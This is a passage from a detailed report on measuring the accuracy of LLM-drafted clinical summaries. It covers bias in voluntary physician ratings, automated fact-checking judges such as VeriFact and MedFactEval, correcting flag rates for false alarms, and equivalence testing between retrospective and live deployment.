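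Twelve of the 100 rated drafts had some potential for harm, and 284 discharges had no rating. If every unrated draft was harmless, the true share with harm potential was

12 / 384 = 3.1%

If every unrated draft had some potential for harm, it was

(12 + 284) / 384 = 77.1%

Without further assumptions, the ratings are compatible with anything in between. Both extremes are very unlikely. Physicians would surely have complained, or stopped using the tool, if three quarters of its drafts had been risky. But any narrower range depends on an assumption about the unrated drafts. Quoting 12% for the whole pilot assumes that these were just like the rated ones, which is hard to believe because physicians were more than five times as likely to rate a draft if they had used it.

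A weaker assumption is that the rated drafts were typical of their own group. The 88 ratings then stand for all 219 used drafts, and the 12 ratings for all 165 unused ones. This calculation requires knowing how the 12 potentially harmful drafts divide between the two groups. Suppose, purely hypothetically, that nine were among the 88 used drafts and three among the 12 unused ones. Then the estimate is

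(219 / 384) × (9 / 88) + (165 / 384) × (3 / 12) = 5.8% + 10.7% = 16.6%

after rounding. The estimate changes a great deal with the split, as these other hypothetical cases show:

| Potentially harmful among 88 used drafts | Potentially harmful among 12 unused drafts | Estimate for all 384 discharges |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0 | 7.8% |
| 11 | 1 | 10.7% |
| 9 | 3 | 16.6% |
| 6 | 6 | 25.4% |

Each rating of an unused draft stands for almost 14 discharges, compared with 2.5 for a used draft. Changing one rating of an unused draft would have moved the estimate by 3.6 percentage points. Reweighting corrects for the imbalance between the groups, but it can't make up for having only 12 ratings in one of them. It also can't correct for selection within a group, for example if physicians mostly rated used drafts on quiet days, when their patients were simpler.

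A draft can count as "used" even if the clinician keeps little of it. *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages* describes a 16-week study at a large academic hospital, where clinicians chose the LLM's draft for 58% of their replies to patients. Only 43% of those replies met the researchers' threshold for keeping a large part of the draft, which was a match of just 10%. By that standard, the drafts contributed much to only about a quarter of all replies. MedAgentBrief's 57% could likewise include summaries that took anywhere from one sentence to nearly everything from the draft.

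### What would random sampling fix?

If the Stanford team had randomly selected 100 of the 384 discharges and obtained a rating for each, the sample would have included, in roughly their true proportions, used and unused drafts, busy days, difficult patients and physicians who dislike filling in forms. If 12 of those drafts had some potential for harm, the 95% confidence interval would be about 6% to 20%. That is still wide, but it is much narrower than 3.1% to 77.1%, and it doesn't require guessing why physicians rated some drafts and not others.

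Random sampling only works if the chosen physicians respond. If 80 of the 100 do, and ten of their drafts have some potential for harm, the share of such drafts in the full sample could be anywhere from 10% to 30%, depending on the missing 20. UC Davis received little more than half of the ratings it asked for. A hospital would therefore do better to follow up on 50 randomly chosen ratings until it has them all than to collect 300 from volunteers. If a physician never replies, an independent reviewer can rate the draft instead, as long as the hospital records the substitution.

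Random sampling doesn't help with errors that raters fail to notice. If physicians overlook half of all omissions, they will overlook about half of them in a random sample too.

### Most users never give feedback

Physicians using MedAgentBrief rated drafts for 26% of discharges, a high share for voluntary feedback. Three studies of tools in wider use show far lower shares. *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records* (Griot, Vanderdonckt and Yuksel, 2025) covers the assistant at Saint-Luc, the Louvain university hospital in Brussels, during its pilot and after its hospital-wide release. *Patient Safety Risks from AI Scribes* (Dai, Huang and colleagues, 2025) analyses written comments from physicians at UCSF. *Deployment-Centered Evaluation* (Unell, Fuentes and colleagues, 2026) uses ratings of a chat tool, most likely Stanford's ChatEHR, inside an academic medical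 centre's EHR.

| Tool | Feedback received | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Louvain assistant, one-month pilot | 47 of 815 answers | 5.8% |
| Louvain assistant, hospital-wide | 190 ratings in five months | Under 1% |
| UCSF AI scribe | 467 of 50,123 visits | 0.9% |
| Chat tool studied by Unell and colleagues | 1,196 of 74,729 interactions | 1.6% |

The Louvain figures are the most useful for a hospital planning a launch, because they follow feedback on one tool from the pilot to wider use. The 28 physicians in the pilot had volunteered and knew that the project team was watching, which probably made them more willing to give feedback. Once 1,028 people had used the assistant, the share of answers with a rating fell to less than a fifth of its pilot level. Griot and colleagues suggest that clinicians are short of time, don't have to respond, and don't think an answer that is just good enough is worth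 rating. During the pilot, physicians also used the assistant to write parts of notes in 73 conversations, none of which received feedback.

Survey responses decline in the same way. In a hospital pilot described in *Clinician Use of a General-Purpose Large Language Model in Hospital Medicine*, 20 of 28 eligible clinicians answered the first survey but only 17 of 35 answered the last. Fifteen of those 17 (88%) said they used the tool at least once per working day. If none of the non-respondents used it that often, the figure for all eligible clinicians would be 43%.

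When feedback is this sparse, a few people can dominate it. At UCSF, 415 of the 470 physicians sent no comments, and one sent 151 of the total of 467. Dai and colleagues used software to group the safety-related comments by topic. Problems with sleep medicine were the second most common topic, after medication errors, apparently because one sleep specialist wrote a great many comments. The scribe did have problems with sleep medicine, but the comments don't show whether it did worse there than in, say, cardiology.

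A lack of error reports also doesn't show that the summaries are accurate. As Dai and colleagues point out, a physician may correct an error without reporting it. This is sensible for a busy physician, since the correction fixes the patient's record and a report would take extra time. But the hospital then learns least about the errors that physicians catch most routinely.

Comments are still worth collecting. The UCSF physicians reported wrong doses, invented conditions and statements attributed to the wrong person, and a hospital can investigate each report without knowing how common that kind of error is. Griot and colleagues conclude that feedback alone is not enough to supervise a tool in routine use, and propose adding automated checks and random sampling of conversations.

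### A thumbs-up is not a fact check

In the Louvain pilot, one physician gave an answer a thumbs-up but commented that the assistant had not reproduced the details of an eye operation accurately. Another marked an answer as a hallucination because it said the team was considering palliative care, which the notes didn't mention, but added that the statement was true. A count of thumbs would have recorded the first answer as a success and the second as a failure.

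Kahl, Frieden and colleagues (2026) saw something similar in *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, when ten physicians at the University of California, San Diego tried out Epic's chart summary tool in a test environment. They rated 133 of 208 summaries as positive, but described problems with some of those 133 in their written comments. Across all the comments, missing information came up 46 times and hallucinations or other errors five times. In one of those five cases, the narrowing of a heart valve was recorded as severe in a note but moderate in the summary.

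At Stanford, users gave a thumbs-up to about two thirds of the ChatEHR responses they rated. But an automated fact check by Shah and colleagues of 719 summaries, drawn from a 10% sample of sessions, found an average of 2.33 unsupported claims per summary, though half the summaries had no more than one. The check may have counted some true statements as unsupported, and most of the responses that users rated were not among those checked. Still, both results could easily be correct, because a physician who wants to know whether a patient has ever had chemotherapy may be happy with a summary that answers the question but gets the date of a scan wrong.

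Physicians' ratings measure whether they got what they wanted from the tool. That matters because physicians won't use a tool they dislike, but a hospital that needs to know whether summaries are accurate has to measure accuracy separately.

### Predicting who will reject an answer

Unell and colleagues tested how well a model can predict which answers users will give a thumbs-down. The model makes its prediction before the chat tool has written anything, using the text of the request, the user's profession and department, and which of two LLMs will answer. They tested it on 19 weeks of new ratings, retraining it after each week with that week's results.

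The model achieved an AUROC (also called AUC) of 0.719, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.670 to 0.767. This means that if one rejected answer and one accepted answer are picked at random, the model gives the rejected one the higher risk score about 72% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The share of answers it classifies correctly is a different measure, which also depends on where the hospital sets the threshold for a warning.

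With a strict threshold, the model flagged 25 of the test answers, 22 of which users had rejected, but it missed the other 146 rejections. With a very lenient threshold, it caught 167 of the 168 rejections but also flagged 248 of the 259 answers that users had accepted. A hospital could use the scores to decide which answers to review more closely, but it would still need to check a random sample to find errors in answers that users accept.

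The user's profession and department, together with the choice of LLM, predicted rejection better than the text of the request did. The prediction model's AUROC was 0.715 without the request text and 0.618 with the text alone.

Nurse practitioners rejected 17% of the answers they rated, physicians 33%, and patient flow coordinators, who help to arrange beds and transfers, 69%. In cardiology, physicians rejected nine of ten answers and nurse practitioners one of 40. When the cardiologists gave reasons, they complained about errors and missing clinical details, so they may have expected more precision. But people in different jobs also ask for different things, and the tool may have served the coordinators worse. Either way, overall approval would rise if a larger share of the ratings came from nurse practitioners, even if the answers stayed the same. A hospital should therefore report ratings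 by profession and check which users are underrepresented. Residents, who write many of the discharge summaries in teaching hospitals, used the tool often but contributed only 21 of the 878 ratings in the final dataset.

The ratings do seem to reflect quality to some extent. Users rejected 47% of the answers they rated from GPT-4o mini and 26% of those from the newer GPT-4.1 mini. The obvious explanation for at least part of this difference is that the newer model is better, though some of it could be due to the two models receiving different requests.

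### Errors that physicians don't notice

People who use automated systems tend to accept plausible output without checking it properly, which researchers call automation bias. PPC Land's *Stanford study finds AI medical models make severe clinical errors* quotes researchers warning that clinicians are more likely to accept a model's errors when the model is usually right.

In the editing experiment by Small and colleagues at New York University, residents changed less of the LLM texts than of the others (31.5% against 44.8%), but more confabulations remained in the LLM texts. Automation bias, or too much trust in a machine, can't easily explain this result, because the residents didn't know which texts came from an LLM, unless they recognised its style. They may also have checked both kinds of text equally well, and the LLM drafts may simply have had more errors to begin with. The senior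 physicians rated only the edited versions, so the experiment can't separate these explanations.

The senior physicians attributed many of the remaining errors to awkward wording and events in the wrong order, and most of the errors were not dramatic.

The percentage edited is a poor substitute for a rating in any case. Small and colleagues counted the fewest character changes that would turn the draft into the final text, and divided that by the length of the longer version. Suppose Mrs. Keller's draft recommends another scan in "six" months and her physician corrects this to "three". In a text of 2,000 characters, that is five changes, or 0.25%. Another physician might rewrite half the draft because she prefers shorter sentences. The first edit could save the patient's life, but it would score far lower than the second. The number of character changes the residents made didn't differ significantly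 between the two kinds of text, partly because the LLM texts were longer.

For ratings, the consequence of missed errors is simple. If physicians raise no false alarms, then

reported error rate = true error rate × share of errors noticed

If 40% of drafts omit something important and physicians notice five in eight of these omissions, they will report omissions in 25% of drafts, the rate reported in the MedAgentBrief pilot. If they later notice only half of the omissions, the reported rate will drop to 20% and the tool will appear to have improved, even though 40% of drafts still omit something important.

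A hospital can estimate the share of errors that physicians notice by having an independent reviewer check some of the same drafts without seeing the physicians' ratings. Suppose the physicians find 20 errors, the reviewer finds 30, and 15 are on both lists. The physicians noticed 15 of the reviewer's 30 errors, or half. If they also noticed half of all the other errors, the total is 20 / 0.5 = 40, five more than the two lists contain together. Biologists use the same method to estimate how many fish are in a lake. The method assumes that physicians are as likely to notice the errors the reviewer finds as any others. But physicians and reviewers will both tend to find the obvious errors and miss the subtle ones, so the true total is probably higher than 40. Both are especially likely to miss omissions because, as Kahl and colleagues note, missing information is harder to detect than a hallucination.

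### What does the treating physician know?

The Louvain patient's treating physician knew that the statement about palliative care was true. An independent reviewer with only the patient's notes would have recorded it as a hallucination, and perhaps a serious one, since a false statement of this kind could change how the next team treats the patient.

The same knowledge can help a treating physician notice when a draft leaves out what she told the family that morning, or presents a diagnosis as certain when the team was still debating it. The MedAgentBrief physicians reported the second problem. A reviewer might find the debate in the notes, but would have more trouble judging how seriously the team took it.

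When the reviewer and the treating physician disagree about a statement, the reviewer can ask the physician about it before calling it a hallucination. The reviewer should ask soon after discharge, while the physician still remembers the patient. The hospital can then record statements that are "true but undocumented" as a separate category. If these are common, the hospital has a problem with its notes as well as its error count.

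Treating physicians don't always know their patients well, however. April Liang, a hospitalist and co-author of the MedAgentBrief study, told Stanford University that the drafts helped her most with complex patients with long hospital stays whom she met shortly before discharge. One draft drew her attention to a patient's anaemia, which was not the main reason for the stay but which the primary care team needed to know about. If the draft had omitted the anaemia, she might not have noticed and might have rated the draft as complete. Physicians who meet a patient late in the stay depend most on the draft and are least able to judge what is missing from it, so rating forms should record how long the physician has been looking after the patient.

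## Can automated checks replace physician ratings?

Physicians rate only a fraction of the drafts that a live tool produces, and they miss some of the errors in the ones they rate. Software can check thousands of drafts, including the ones physicians ignore. In validation studies of three automated checkers, the software agreed with physicians roughly as well as physicians agreed with one another. But the studies used small or unusual sets of records, and false alarms from even a fairly accurate checker can more than double the measured error rate. Hospitals can hand most of the checking to software only if physicians keep measuring how often the software is wrong.

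### Checking every claim against the record

Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues (2025), in *VeriFact*, describe a system that works through a summary one claim at a time.

1. An LLM splits the summary into single claims. "Her kidney function worsened and the team stopped lisinopril" becomes two claims.
2. The same LLM splits the patient's notes into facts and stores them in a database.
3. For each claim, a search program retrieves up to 50 facts that resemble it in meaning or wording.
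4. An LLM judge compares the claim with these facts, labels it "supported", "not supported" or "not addressed", and gives a reason.

"Not supported" covers claims that the record contradicts or only partly supports. "Not addressed" means that the record doesn't mention the matter, so the claim is either a hallucination or true but undocumented.

In one example, VeriFact split the hospital course of a 77-year-old man with an infected bile duct into 30 claims and labelled 27 of them as supported. One of the other three was that doctors had put him on a ventilator because of worsening septic shock, but according to the notes, they had done it for a procedure. A busy physician could easily miss that mistake, since septic shock is a plausible reason in a patient that ill.

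An LLM judge's verdicts depend on its prompt. *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop* (2026) instructs its judge to count a wrong degree of certainty as a contradiction, so "pneumonia" is an error if the reference says only "possible pneumonia". It also instructs the judge not to accept a claim just because it is plausible. Without these rules, the judge would presumably report fewer errors in the same summaries.

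The error rate also depends on how finely the software splits the text. *MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief* cites a finding that some LLMs extract up to 2.6 times as many facts per sentence as others. A summary with two wrong claims has an error rate of 10% if the software finds 20 claims in it and 4% if it finds 50. Counting errors per summary, as Stanford does for ChatEHR, reduces this problem. Splitting can also create errors. One summary listed several tests and then the diseases they ruled out, and the LLM extracted the claim that an ultrasound of the heart showed no infection around the eyes.

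### Is VeriFact better than a clinician?

Chung and colleagues tested VeriFact on the records of 100 patients from MIMIC-III, a public collection of notes from a Boston hospital between 2001 and 2012, mostly from intensive care. Three clinicians labelled each of 13,290 statements, and the majority label became the reference answer. Additional physicians decided the label when all three disagreed. The work took 1,618 hours, or about two and a half minutes per label.

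VeriFact's best agreement with the reference answers, 92.7%, is for whole sentences, while the best agreement between clinicians, 88.5%, is for single claims. The abstract compares these two figures and suggests that VeriFact is better than the average clinician at this task. The results below compare like with like for LLM-written summaries.

| | Clinicians' agreement with each other | VeriFact's agreement with the reference |
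|---|---|---|
| Single claims | 88.5% | 88.8% |
| Whole sentences | 84.7% | 92.7% |

Even these rows favour VeriFact, because a majority vote removes many individual mistakes, so a good rater will agree with it more often than with any one colleague. If there were only two labels and clinicians made mistakes independently, two clinicians who agree on 88.5% of claims would each be right about 94% of the time (0.94² + 0.06² ≈ 0.887), which is better than VeriFact's 88.8%. For sentences, the same calculation gives clinicians about 92%, roughly level with VeriFact. Real clinicians share some mistakes, so these are rough estimates, but "about as good as a clinician" seems fairer than "better". HLTH's *Stanford’s VeriFact Uses AI To Verify LLM-Generated Clinical Records* (2026) gives 93.2% for the version that appeared in NEJM AI and compares it with the same 88.5%.

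A bigger concern is that most claims in the LLM-written summaries were true, and clinicians easily agree on those. Agreement was only 34% on the individual claims that at least one of the three clinicians had marked "not supported". Some disagreement is inevitable when claims are selected this way, but the figure would have been much higher if the clinicians had recognised the same errors. The reference answers are therefore least reliable for unsupported claims, which are the ones a hospital wants to find.

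VeriFact also did worse on summaries written by physicians, where agreement on single claims was about 79% even after the researchers merged the two negative labels. The physicians had included information that wasn't in the available notes, and Chung and colleagues expect a similar decline when a physician adds such information to an LLM draft. The method is therefore better suited to drafts than to signed summaries, which are what the next clinician reads.

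VeriFact treats the record as true, so an error pasted into a progress note will count as supported. In this test, the same Llama 3.1 model wrote the summaries and judged them, and it may have misread a note the same way twice. Hospitals that want to try other judges can use *MIMIC-III-Ext-VeriFact-BHC* (Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2026), which contains 13,070 labelled statements with verdicts from newer models such as Qwen 3 and Gemma 3.

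### Three key facts per patient

VeriFact checks only what a summary says, so it can't find omissions. MedFactEval, which Stanford researchers published together with MedAgentBrief, checks whether a summary includes the facts it should. A senior physician reads the original discharge summary and picks three facts that a good summary must include, such as a new diagnosis, a change of treatment or a follow-up appointment. An LLM can suggest candidates. A jury of ten LLMs then decides by majority whether the draft includes each fact. The same jury also judges whether the draft contradicts the fact.

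The researchers tested the jury on 90 key facts about 30 patients with hospital stays of 2 to 14 days. Two versions of MedAgentBrief, one running on GPT-4o and one on DeepSeek-R1, each summarised all 30 stays. For each of the 60 summaries, seven physicians judged whether each of the patient's key facts was present. The table shows agreement with the physicians' majority as Cohen's kappa, where 100% is perfect.

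| Summaries written by | LLM jury | Single physician |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o version (30) | 81% | 67% |
| DeepSeek-R1 version (30) | 75% | about 73% |

This comparison is fairer than VeriFact's because the researchers compared each physician with the majority of the other six. For the GPT-4o summaries, the jury's lead was 15 points (95% confidence interval −1 to 29). The study therefore shows that the jury isn't much worse than a physician, which is what the researchers set out to test, but not that it is better. A cheaper jury of three models also passed the test.

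MedFactEval can reveal large problems. Summaries that GPT-4o wrote from a single prompt contained only 48% of the key facts. The share rose to 65% with MedAgentBrief, which uses several steps.

High agreement on key facts is weak evidence about other errors, though. Suppose the three key facts for Mrs. Keller are her pneumonia, the stopped lisinopril and the follow-up scan. A draft that includes all three scores 100%, even if it also lists a blood thinner she was never prescribed. The jury and the physicians would agree perfectly about this draft because they checked only those three facts. Kappa measures how closely the LLMs' ratings match the physicians' when both check the same facts, but it doesn't measure how many errors are in the rest of the text. Physicians also choose the facts for their importance, so a hospital can't treat them as a random sample of the record.

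Some types of key fact were also tested much better than others. Of the 90 facts, 46 were diagnoses and only five were follow-up actions. The seven physicians didn't judge contradictions, so the evidence for that part of the method comes from the team's own review of the jury's findings. The review did turn up some good catches, including a summary that presented a patient's switch from one blood thinner to another as the start of a new treatment, which hid that the patient had been on a different drug before.

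In live use, somebody has to choose the facts to check for patients who don't have a discharge summary yet. The Stanford team proposed that a clinician name a few for each patient and that the jury then check the draft against them immediately. This seems workable for three facts, but the jury won't check for a nodule that the physician has forgotten to list.

### Letting an LLM fill in the rating form

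The third method uses an LLM judge instead of a physician to rate clinical summaries on the same nine-item form, the PDSQI-9. The judge receives the notes, the summary and the form's scoring rules, and scores each item.

Hospitals can now get this judge for free. In November 2026, UW Health, the University of Wisconsin's health system, announced that the judge was available through Epic's open-source repository, including to hospitals that don't use Epic. The judge flags poor summaries but doesn't correct them. According to WisBusiness' *UW Health* (2026), UW Health already uses it to monitor AI summaries and AI-drafted clinic notes.

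*Automating Evaluation of AI Text Generation in Healthcare* describes the validation, which used 200 summaries that physicians had already rated. The researchers used 160 to develop the automated judges and 40 to test them, comparing their scores with the physicians' item by item. The best judge agreed with the physicians about as closely as they agreed with each other, and it took seconds per summary, compared with about ten minutes for a physician.

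An automated judge's agreement with physicians means more when the physicians agree with each other. In *Development and Validation of the Provider Documentation Summarization Quality Instrument*, a single physician's rating had a reliability of only about 0.57, even though half of the summaries were made deliberately bad. A judge that does as well as one physician is useful for tracking a monthly average, but it can't establish whether a particular summary is safe.

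The judge has a clear advantage over a panel of physicians because its strictness doesn't depend on who is on duty that month, at least as long as nobody changes the model. It also scores thoroughness, so unlike VeriFact it takes some account of omissions, but a drop in that score from 4.2 to 4.0 doesn't show what is missing.

Epic helped build and test the judge, and it sells summary tools that hospitals will use the judge to grade. Anyone can inspect the scoring rules and the code, which makes deliberate favouritism unlikely. A hospital should still compare the judge's scores with its own physicians' scores before relying on the judge.

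### Is one claim in eight wrong?

In August 2026, Bodanki, Capone and colleagues posted a medRxiv preprint evaluating Epic IP Insights, a summary tool built into the EHR. It covered 706 summaries from 445 patient encounters at Mount Sinai, a New York health system with seven hospitals. The team built a detector that splits each summary into individual claims and flags hallucinations. It flagged 11.79% of 40,452 claims, according to Yesil Science's *Hospital AI Tool Hallucinates Twelve Percent of Time* (2026).

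Yesil Science's conclusion that the tool fabricated nearly one in eight clinical facts is too strong, because a flag from the detector does not prove fabrication. The team developed the detector on 30 summaries, validated it on five others containing 295 claims, and then applied it to the remaining 671 summaries. In the five validation summaries, the detector and physicians agreed on 96.95% of claims and disagreed on nine.

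An overall agreement rate doesn't distinguish false alarms from missed errors. Suppose 30 of the 295 claims were truly unsupported. If all nine disagreements were false alarms, the detector found every error but wrongly flagged 3.4% of the supported claims. If all nine were missed errors, it raised no false alarms but found only 70% of the errors. Its results on the other 671 summaries would imply that 8.7% of claims were truly unsupported in the first case and 16.8% in the second. The 295 claims also came from only five summaries, and claims from the same summary tend to be right or wrong for the same reasons, so one patient with an unusually messy chart could have changed the results considerably.

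The flags average about seven per summary. Stanford's check found 2.33 unsupported claims per summary in ChatEHR, but the two figures aren't comparable because the teams used different detectors and the summaries may have differed in length.

The tool used an average of only 5.8% of the available notes. Because notes repeat each other a great deal, it may have missed less than the 94% of the information that Yesil Science implies. But a detector that checks only what the summary contains can't measure how much the summary left out.

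The team also had the tool generate summaries a second time. Of 385 pairs, 32.7% were identical in wording and 37.9% in meaning. A hospital that wants to check what a physician saw therefore has to store that exact text, because running the tool again would produce a different summary about two times in three.

### How false alarms distort a rate

A judge's accuracy has two parts. Sensitivity is the share of unsupported claims that it flags, and specificity is the share of supported claims that it leaves alone. The flagged share is made up of correct flags and false alarms:

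flagged share = sensitivity × true share + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true share)

Solving for the true share gives

true share = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Epidemiologists use the same correction to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. The table applies it to the 11.79% from Mount Sinai, with assumed values for the detector's accuracy.

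| Sensitivity | Specificity | True share of unsupported claims |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.99 | 12.1% |
| 0.90 | 0.97 | 10.1% |
| 0.90 | 0.95 | 8.0% |
| 0.90 | 0.92 | 4.6% |
| 0.80 | 0.97 | 11.4% |

In the second row, about 101 of every 1,000 claims are unsupported. The detector flags 91 of these and 27 of the 899 supported claims, making 118 flags. In the fourth row, only 46 claims are unsupported. The detector flags 42 of these and 76 supported claims, again making 118 flags. The hospital can't distinguish the two cases by the flags alone, although the summarisation tool makes more than twice as many errors in the second row as in the fourth.

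Specificity matters so much because most claims are correct. If a check wrongly flags even a small percentage of them, false alarms can outnumber correct flags, even when the check catches nearly every error. At a specificity of 0.88, the formula gives a result slightly below zero, which means that false alarms alone could explain every flag.

A biased judge can usually show whether a tool is getting better or worse, but it understates the change. With a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.97, a fall in the true error rate from 10% to 5% would lower the flagged share from 11.7% to 7.4%. The hospital would see a drop of a little over a third when errors had halved. This assumes that the judge is equally accurate before and after the change. If a new summary tool makes subtler mistakes than the old one, the judge may miss more of them, and the tool will look better than it is.

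### When people and software use different forms

Sensitivity and specificity can be estimated only if physicians and the judge answer the same question about the same summaries. *Evaluating AI Generated Summaries for Cancer Patients* (Ahmad, Shyu and colleagues, 2026) shows what happens when they don't. The researchers work for Careology, whose app lets cancer patients record their symptoms, medication and mood. Claude Sonnet 3.7 summarised these entries for clinicians, and staff at Guy's and St Thomas', an NHS trust in London, tested the summaries before Careology brought them to market.

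Nineteen participants opened patients' profiles, read the summaries and rated them from 1 to 5 for qualities such as accuracy, completeness and clarity. Most ratings were 4 or 5. Separately, a model from the French company Mistral scored 103 summaries from 0 to 1 on a different form, which included helpfulness and professional style. Its scores averaged 0.94 for faithfulness and 0.86 for completeness.

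The clinicians and the judge both gave good scores, but they used different forms, so the scores can't be compared directly, as Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge. The study therefore can't show whether the judge agreed with the clinicians, how many of the errors found by clinicians it would also have caught, or how often it would have raised a false alarm. Giving the judge the clinicians' form would have solved this with almost no extra work.

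The judge's completeness scores show why such a comparison matters. Some were very low, suggesting that the summaries lacked important clinical information. When the team read those summaries, they found that the scores were low mainly because the summaries didn't repeat the patient's name after the first sentence. A hospital that tracked the completeness score without reading any summaries could have spent weeks on a problem that doesn't matter to clinicians.

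The clinicians' ratings were misleading in a different way. Summaries with apparent dosing errors got an overall quality score of only 2 out of 5, but the team found that the model had never received the medication information the clinicians expected. Rewriting the prompt to demand more care with doses wouldn't have helped, because the fault was in the data feed. In other cases, clinicians thought the data was outdated because the summary didn't show what period it covered.

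A judge that is given only the model's input would probably have missed the medication problem, because the summary could match that input and still be wrong about the patient. To catch such errors, the judge needs the full record, which the clinicians had. The hospital should also log the model's input, so that it can tell whether the model summarised the data badly or received incomplete data.

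### Who should check what?

It makes sense to run automated checks on every draft summary, or on a large random sample, because software can cover a large number of them. Physicians can then recheck a small random subset of the results, since they are good at judging how much a flag matters.

Suppose the software flags 1,179 of 10,000 claims. Physicians recheck 200 flagged claims and 400 unflagged ones, picked at random, without knowing which are which. They find that 150 of the flagged claims (75%) and four of the unflagged ones (1%) really are unsupported. The estimate for all 10,000 claims is then

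0.1179 × 75% + 0.8821 × 1% = 9.7%

with a margin of error of about 1.1 percentage points either way. If the physicians had instead checked 600 random claims without any help from software, the margin would have been about 2.4 points. The software thus more than halves the uncertainty for the same number of physician checks. At the pace of VeriFact's clinicians, 600 checks take about 24 hours. Both margins assume that claims are independent, so the hospital should spread the checks over many summaries, even though opening more charts takes longer.

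The recheck has to include unflagged claims. If physicians recheck only flagged claims, they can remove false alarms but won't find errors the software missed, so the corrected error rate will be too low.

Omissions need their own sample, because flagging claims in a draft doesn't catch facts that are missing from it. Physicians can read a few dozen charts each month and list what the drafts left out. If the hospital also uses a key-fact jury, it can compare the jury's results with these lists to see which kinds of omission the chosen facts don't cover.

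These estimates hold only for the judge that produced the flags. *Mitigating hallucinations in healthcare LLMs with granular fact-checking and domain-specific adaptation* (2025) notes that LLM judges can give different verdicts on the same text and are hard to audit. Providers also update them. If an update lowers the judge's specificity from 0.97 to 0.92 while the true share stays at 10%, the flagged share rises from 11.7% to 16.2%, and the summary tool would appear to have suddenly become much worse.

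Before switching to a new judge, a hospital can test it on stored claims that physicians have labelled, then run the old and new judges side by side on current drafts for a few weeks. It also needs some fresh physician labels, since the stored claims come from older summaries and may not contain the kinds of mistakes the current tool makes. If the hospital replaces the judge and the summary tool in the same month, it won't know which change affected the score, so it should change one at a time.

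## What would show that a retrospective result carries over to routine use?

A retrospective result carries over if it holds in routine use within a margin that the hospital chose beforehand. Suppose physicians found 88% of a tool's drafts acceptable in a test on old records, and 86% acceptable in its first six months of daily use. Whether those figures are close enough depends on the margin, how the hospital obtained the figures, and how many drafts the physicians rated.

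### Seven conditions for a fair comparison

| Condition | What a hospital can't conclude without it |
|---|---|
| Same configuration (model version, prompt, input data and settings) | That the tool it tested is the one that kept its quality |
| Same measure, applied to the same kind of text | That similar scores mean similar quality |
| Comparable raters | That a change in the score comes from the drafts and not from the people judging them |
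| Random or complete sample of live cases | That the score describes all drafts and not just those that somebody chose to rate |
| Adjustment for case mix | That the tool does as well as before on the same kinds of patient |
| Margin fixed in advance | That the live result is close enough by a standard chosen without knowing it |
| Enough time to include model updates | That the quality will last |

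Hospitals tend to rate drafts before launch and signed documents afterwards, so they can easily change what they are measuring without noticing. In the Kyoto trial, reported in *Evaluating an LLM-assisted workflow for clinical documentation*, documents that physicians had edited from LLM drafts received the highest average quality scores, while unedited LLM documents scored lowest on most measures. A hospital that made this switch would probably see its score rise because physicians had edited the drafts, even if the drafts themselves had got slightly worse.

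It makes sense to report both adjusted and unadjusted scores. If the hospital reweights the test result to its own mix of patients, it can see whether the tool still does as well on each kind of patient. The unadjusted live score describes the drafts that physicians get.

A hospital has to first compare its test results with live use of the same version, then repeat the comparison whenever the model changes, because keeping the configuration fixed seems to conflict with waiting for updates. If quality stays stable through several updates, the hospital has some reason to trust the product, not just one version. Users also change over time. Subramanian and Rosner ask whether summaries will improve as the tools learn from physicians, or whether physicians will start to write like the tools, errors included. They call for long studies at several hospitals to find out.

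Few hospitals will meet all seven conditions. Sampling and the choice of measure probably deserve the most effort, because no later analysis can recover ratings that nobody collected. A hospital can adjust for case mix afterwards if it has recorded variables such as length of stay, and setting a margin in advance takes almost no effort.

### Why "no significant difference" isn't enough

Finding no statistically significant difference between test and live scores doesn't show that the scores are alike. Suppose a hospital rates 30 drafts before launch and finds 27 acceptable, then rates 30 live drafts and finds 22 acceptable. The acceptable share has fallen from 90% to 73%, but the difference isn't significant (p is about 0.1). The fewer drafts a hospital rates, the more likely it is to find no significant difference even when quality has fallen.

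In the earlier Imperial College study, Goldsmith and colleagues pooled 48 ratings, including eight rejections, and found no significant association between the verdict and whether the patient had come in through the emergency department, as about three quarters had (p = 0.15). But even if all eight rejected summaries had belonged to emergency patients, a simple exact test of rejected against accepted summaries would not have reached significance. The study was too small to detect even that pattern, and the researchers say a larger sample is necessary.

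An equivalence test reverses the burden of proof. The hospital starts by assuming that quality has changed by at least the margin, and drops this assumption only if the data rule it out. Take the 88% and 86% from above, a margin of 5 points and 300 ratings at each stage. The standard error of the difference is

√(0.88 × 0.12 / 300 + 0.86 × 0.14 / 300) = 2.74 percentage points

The 90% confidence interval is −2 ± 1.645 × 2.74, which runs from −6.5 to +2.5 points.

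| Ratings at each stage | 90% interval for the change | Equivalent within 5 points? |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | −6.5 to +2.5 | Not shown |
| 1,000 | −4.5 to +0.5 | Yes |

With 300 ratings, the result is inconclusive because quality may have improved slightly or fallen by more than the hospital can accept. An ordinary significance test would give "no significant difference" in both rows. With 10,000 ratings at each stage, the same two-point fall would be statistically significant but still well within the margin.

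The interval is 90% rather than 95% because the method combines two one-sided tests, each with a 5% risk of error. One test rules out a fall of 5 points or more, and the other rules out a rise of that size. A hospital that would accept a rise needs only the first, called a non-inferiority test.

If quality hasn't changed, a hospital needs about 720 ratings at each stage for an 80% chance of showing equivalence within five points. At ten minutes per rating, that is 120 hours of physicians' time per stage. If quality has really fallen by two points, the hospital needs about 1,550 ratings per stage, because only three points of the five-point margin are left.

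### How large a decline is tolerable?

The margin should depend on what a decline would mean for patients. In a hospital with 10,000 discharges a year, a 5-point decline would mean 500 more unacceptable drafts. That may be tolerable if "unacceptable" mostly means long-winded. A 5-point margin is far too wide for dangerous errors, because it would let their rate rise from 1% to almost 6%. A one-point margin for these errors would require roughly 1,700 ratings at each stage, so most hospitals will have to investigate them one by one.

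Careless rating makes equivalence easier to show. Suppose the true share of unacceptable drafts rises from 12% to 20%, but raters notice only half of them. The measured share then rises from 6% to 10%. With enough ratings, this 4-point rise passes an equivalence test with a 5-point margin, even though the true rise is 8 points. A hospital can guard against this by giving raters some drafts with known errors and counting how many of those errors they find.

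### What does each design isolate?

| Design | What it isolates | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Silent run | The effect of current, unfinished charts and live data feeds | What physicians do with the drafts |
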